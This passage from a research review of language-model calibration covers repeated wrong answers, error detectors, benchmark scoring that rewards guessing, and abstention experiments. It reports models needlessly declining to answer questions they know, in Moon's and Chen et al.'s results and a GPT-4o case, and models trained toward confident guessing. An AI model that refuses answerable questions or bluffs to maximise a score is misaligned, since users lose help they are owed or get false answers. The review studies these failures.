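Tan and colleagues didn't test P(IK). In P(IK) training, a question the model gets wrong on all 30 attempts gets 30 "I don't know" labels, whether or not the answers match. A P(IK) estimator could therefore learn to give such questions low reports, if the model's internal state distinguishes them from questions the model gets right. The results for probes suggest that it often does, though these probes use the answer as well as the question.

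Confidence that a model expresses in words seems to be the least useful signal for detecting persistent errors. Kim and colleagues compared published detectors and found that those using verbal signals caught these errors least often, while those using internal states did best among the detectors based on uncertainty. This is partly a result of the definition, since a persistent error is one where the model never expresses doubt. The comparison also included only two verbal methods.

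However, detectors don't always do worse on questions a model never gets right. Without the instruction about saying "I don't know", seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 34% of Kim and colleagues' persistent errors and 36% of the errors that some variation corrected. With the instruction, they missed 50% of the few persistent errors that remained and 36% of the others. One likely reason is that many of the original persistent errors had varied wrong answers, which are easier to detect. Results differed greatly between detectors, so even the difference between 50% and 36% is uncertain.

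The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. In Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe of its own internal state detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.83. A probe of Llama 3.1 70B's internal state as it read the same answers reached 0.87, and a probe of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.81. Since the smaller outside model did nearly as well, the probe of Qwen's own state may mostly detect how plausible the answer is and use little information specific to Qwen.

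### Why would a model repeat one wrong answer?

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way researchers score models rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with even a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by answering, so declining is never the best choice. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers this way. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may therefore train them to guess.

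This incentive could explain why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it gives the same wrong answer every time. It also doesn't require the model to misjudge its chances, since a model that correctly estimated a 10% chance of being right would still do best to answer.

Kalai and colleagues also analyse errors from earlier in training, when a model learns to predict text. They prove that if facts are arbitrary, as birthdays are, a well-calibrated model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But a model with no information about a birthday is unlikely to favour one wrong date, so its wrong answers should usually vary when it is asked repeatedly.

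Other causes could also produce repeated errors. Training text contains falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models reproduce them. A model may also be bad at a particular kind of task, such as counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

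Tan and colleagues likewise suggest common misconceptions as a possible cause, though they didn't test this. The small overlap between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 70B is weak evidence against it. Widespread misconceptions should affect both models, but the Llama model is five times larger and may simply have learned more of the right answers.

Later training may also make models more likely to repeat whatever answer they favour. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared four families of open models before and after training on people's or other models' preferences between responses. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Choosing a suitable temperature for each version removed most of the difference in calibration, which suggests that the training had mainly concentrated probability on options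 the models already favoured. At any fixed temperature, this would also make a model give the same wrong answer more often when that answer was already its favourite.

### Refusing to answer known questions

A model can also make the opposite mistake and deny knowing an answer it reliably gets right. If its success rate on a question is 1 and it says "no" when asked whether it knows the answer, the gap is −1. This mistake also occurs far from the middle of the range of success rates.

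Moon's main experiment measured how often models decline when they could have answered. He gave 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 500 short factual questions and told them how he would score their answers. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one 0, and abstaining t, so answering gave a higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above t. When the prompt also told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5. Raising t to 0.9 changed this by less than a percentage point.

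The published scores imply that if the models had always answered, they would have been right on about 47% of the questions. They therefore withheld right answers to at least 40% of the questions. Moon took only one answer per question, at temperature 0, so the models may get some of these questions right only some of the time. Some of the abstentions were reasonable, because a model with a 40% chance of being right should decline when t is 0.5. But many were needless, because when Moon instead accepted only answers whose P(True), recalibrated on labelled answers, was above 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

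The models' problem was mostly where they set the threshold for answering, not how they ranked the questions. When Moon compared the same number of answers from each method, he found no clear evidence that selecting questions by P(True) worked better than letting the models choose. The recalibration also required labels from similar questions. When he calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to a set with many obscure subjects, it no longer had an advantage at t = 0.5.

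In a further experiment, Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow stated confidence thresholds. At t = 0.75, a threshold not used in training, the model declined 94% to 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly and that had a recalibrated P(True) above 0.75. These are probably the best examples here of a model refusing to answer questions it knows. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question raised the share it answered from 1% to at least 93%. Its refusals therefore depended more on the wording of the prompt than on what it knew.

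Training can also make a model decline almost everything. In *Know More, Know Clearer*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods on SelfAware, the set of answerable and unanswerable questions. With one existing method, Know What, Qwen2.5-7B declined 98.2% of the unanswerable questions but also 98.0% of the answerable ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. The second figure overstates how often the model declined needlessly, because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. With the method Chen and colleagues propose, the model answered 63% of the answerable questions.

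Larger models also sometimes decline to answer too readily. Moon cites a result from Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions, though its instructions set the confidence threshold for answering at only 10%. If these questions had four options, as in the experiment described earlier, a blind guess would have been right 25% of the time, so the model should have answered all of them.

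Models can also answer too readily under the same kind of rule. Moon reports that four frontier models tested in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, so less than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, must have been correct.
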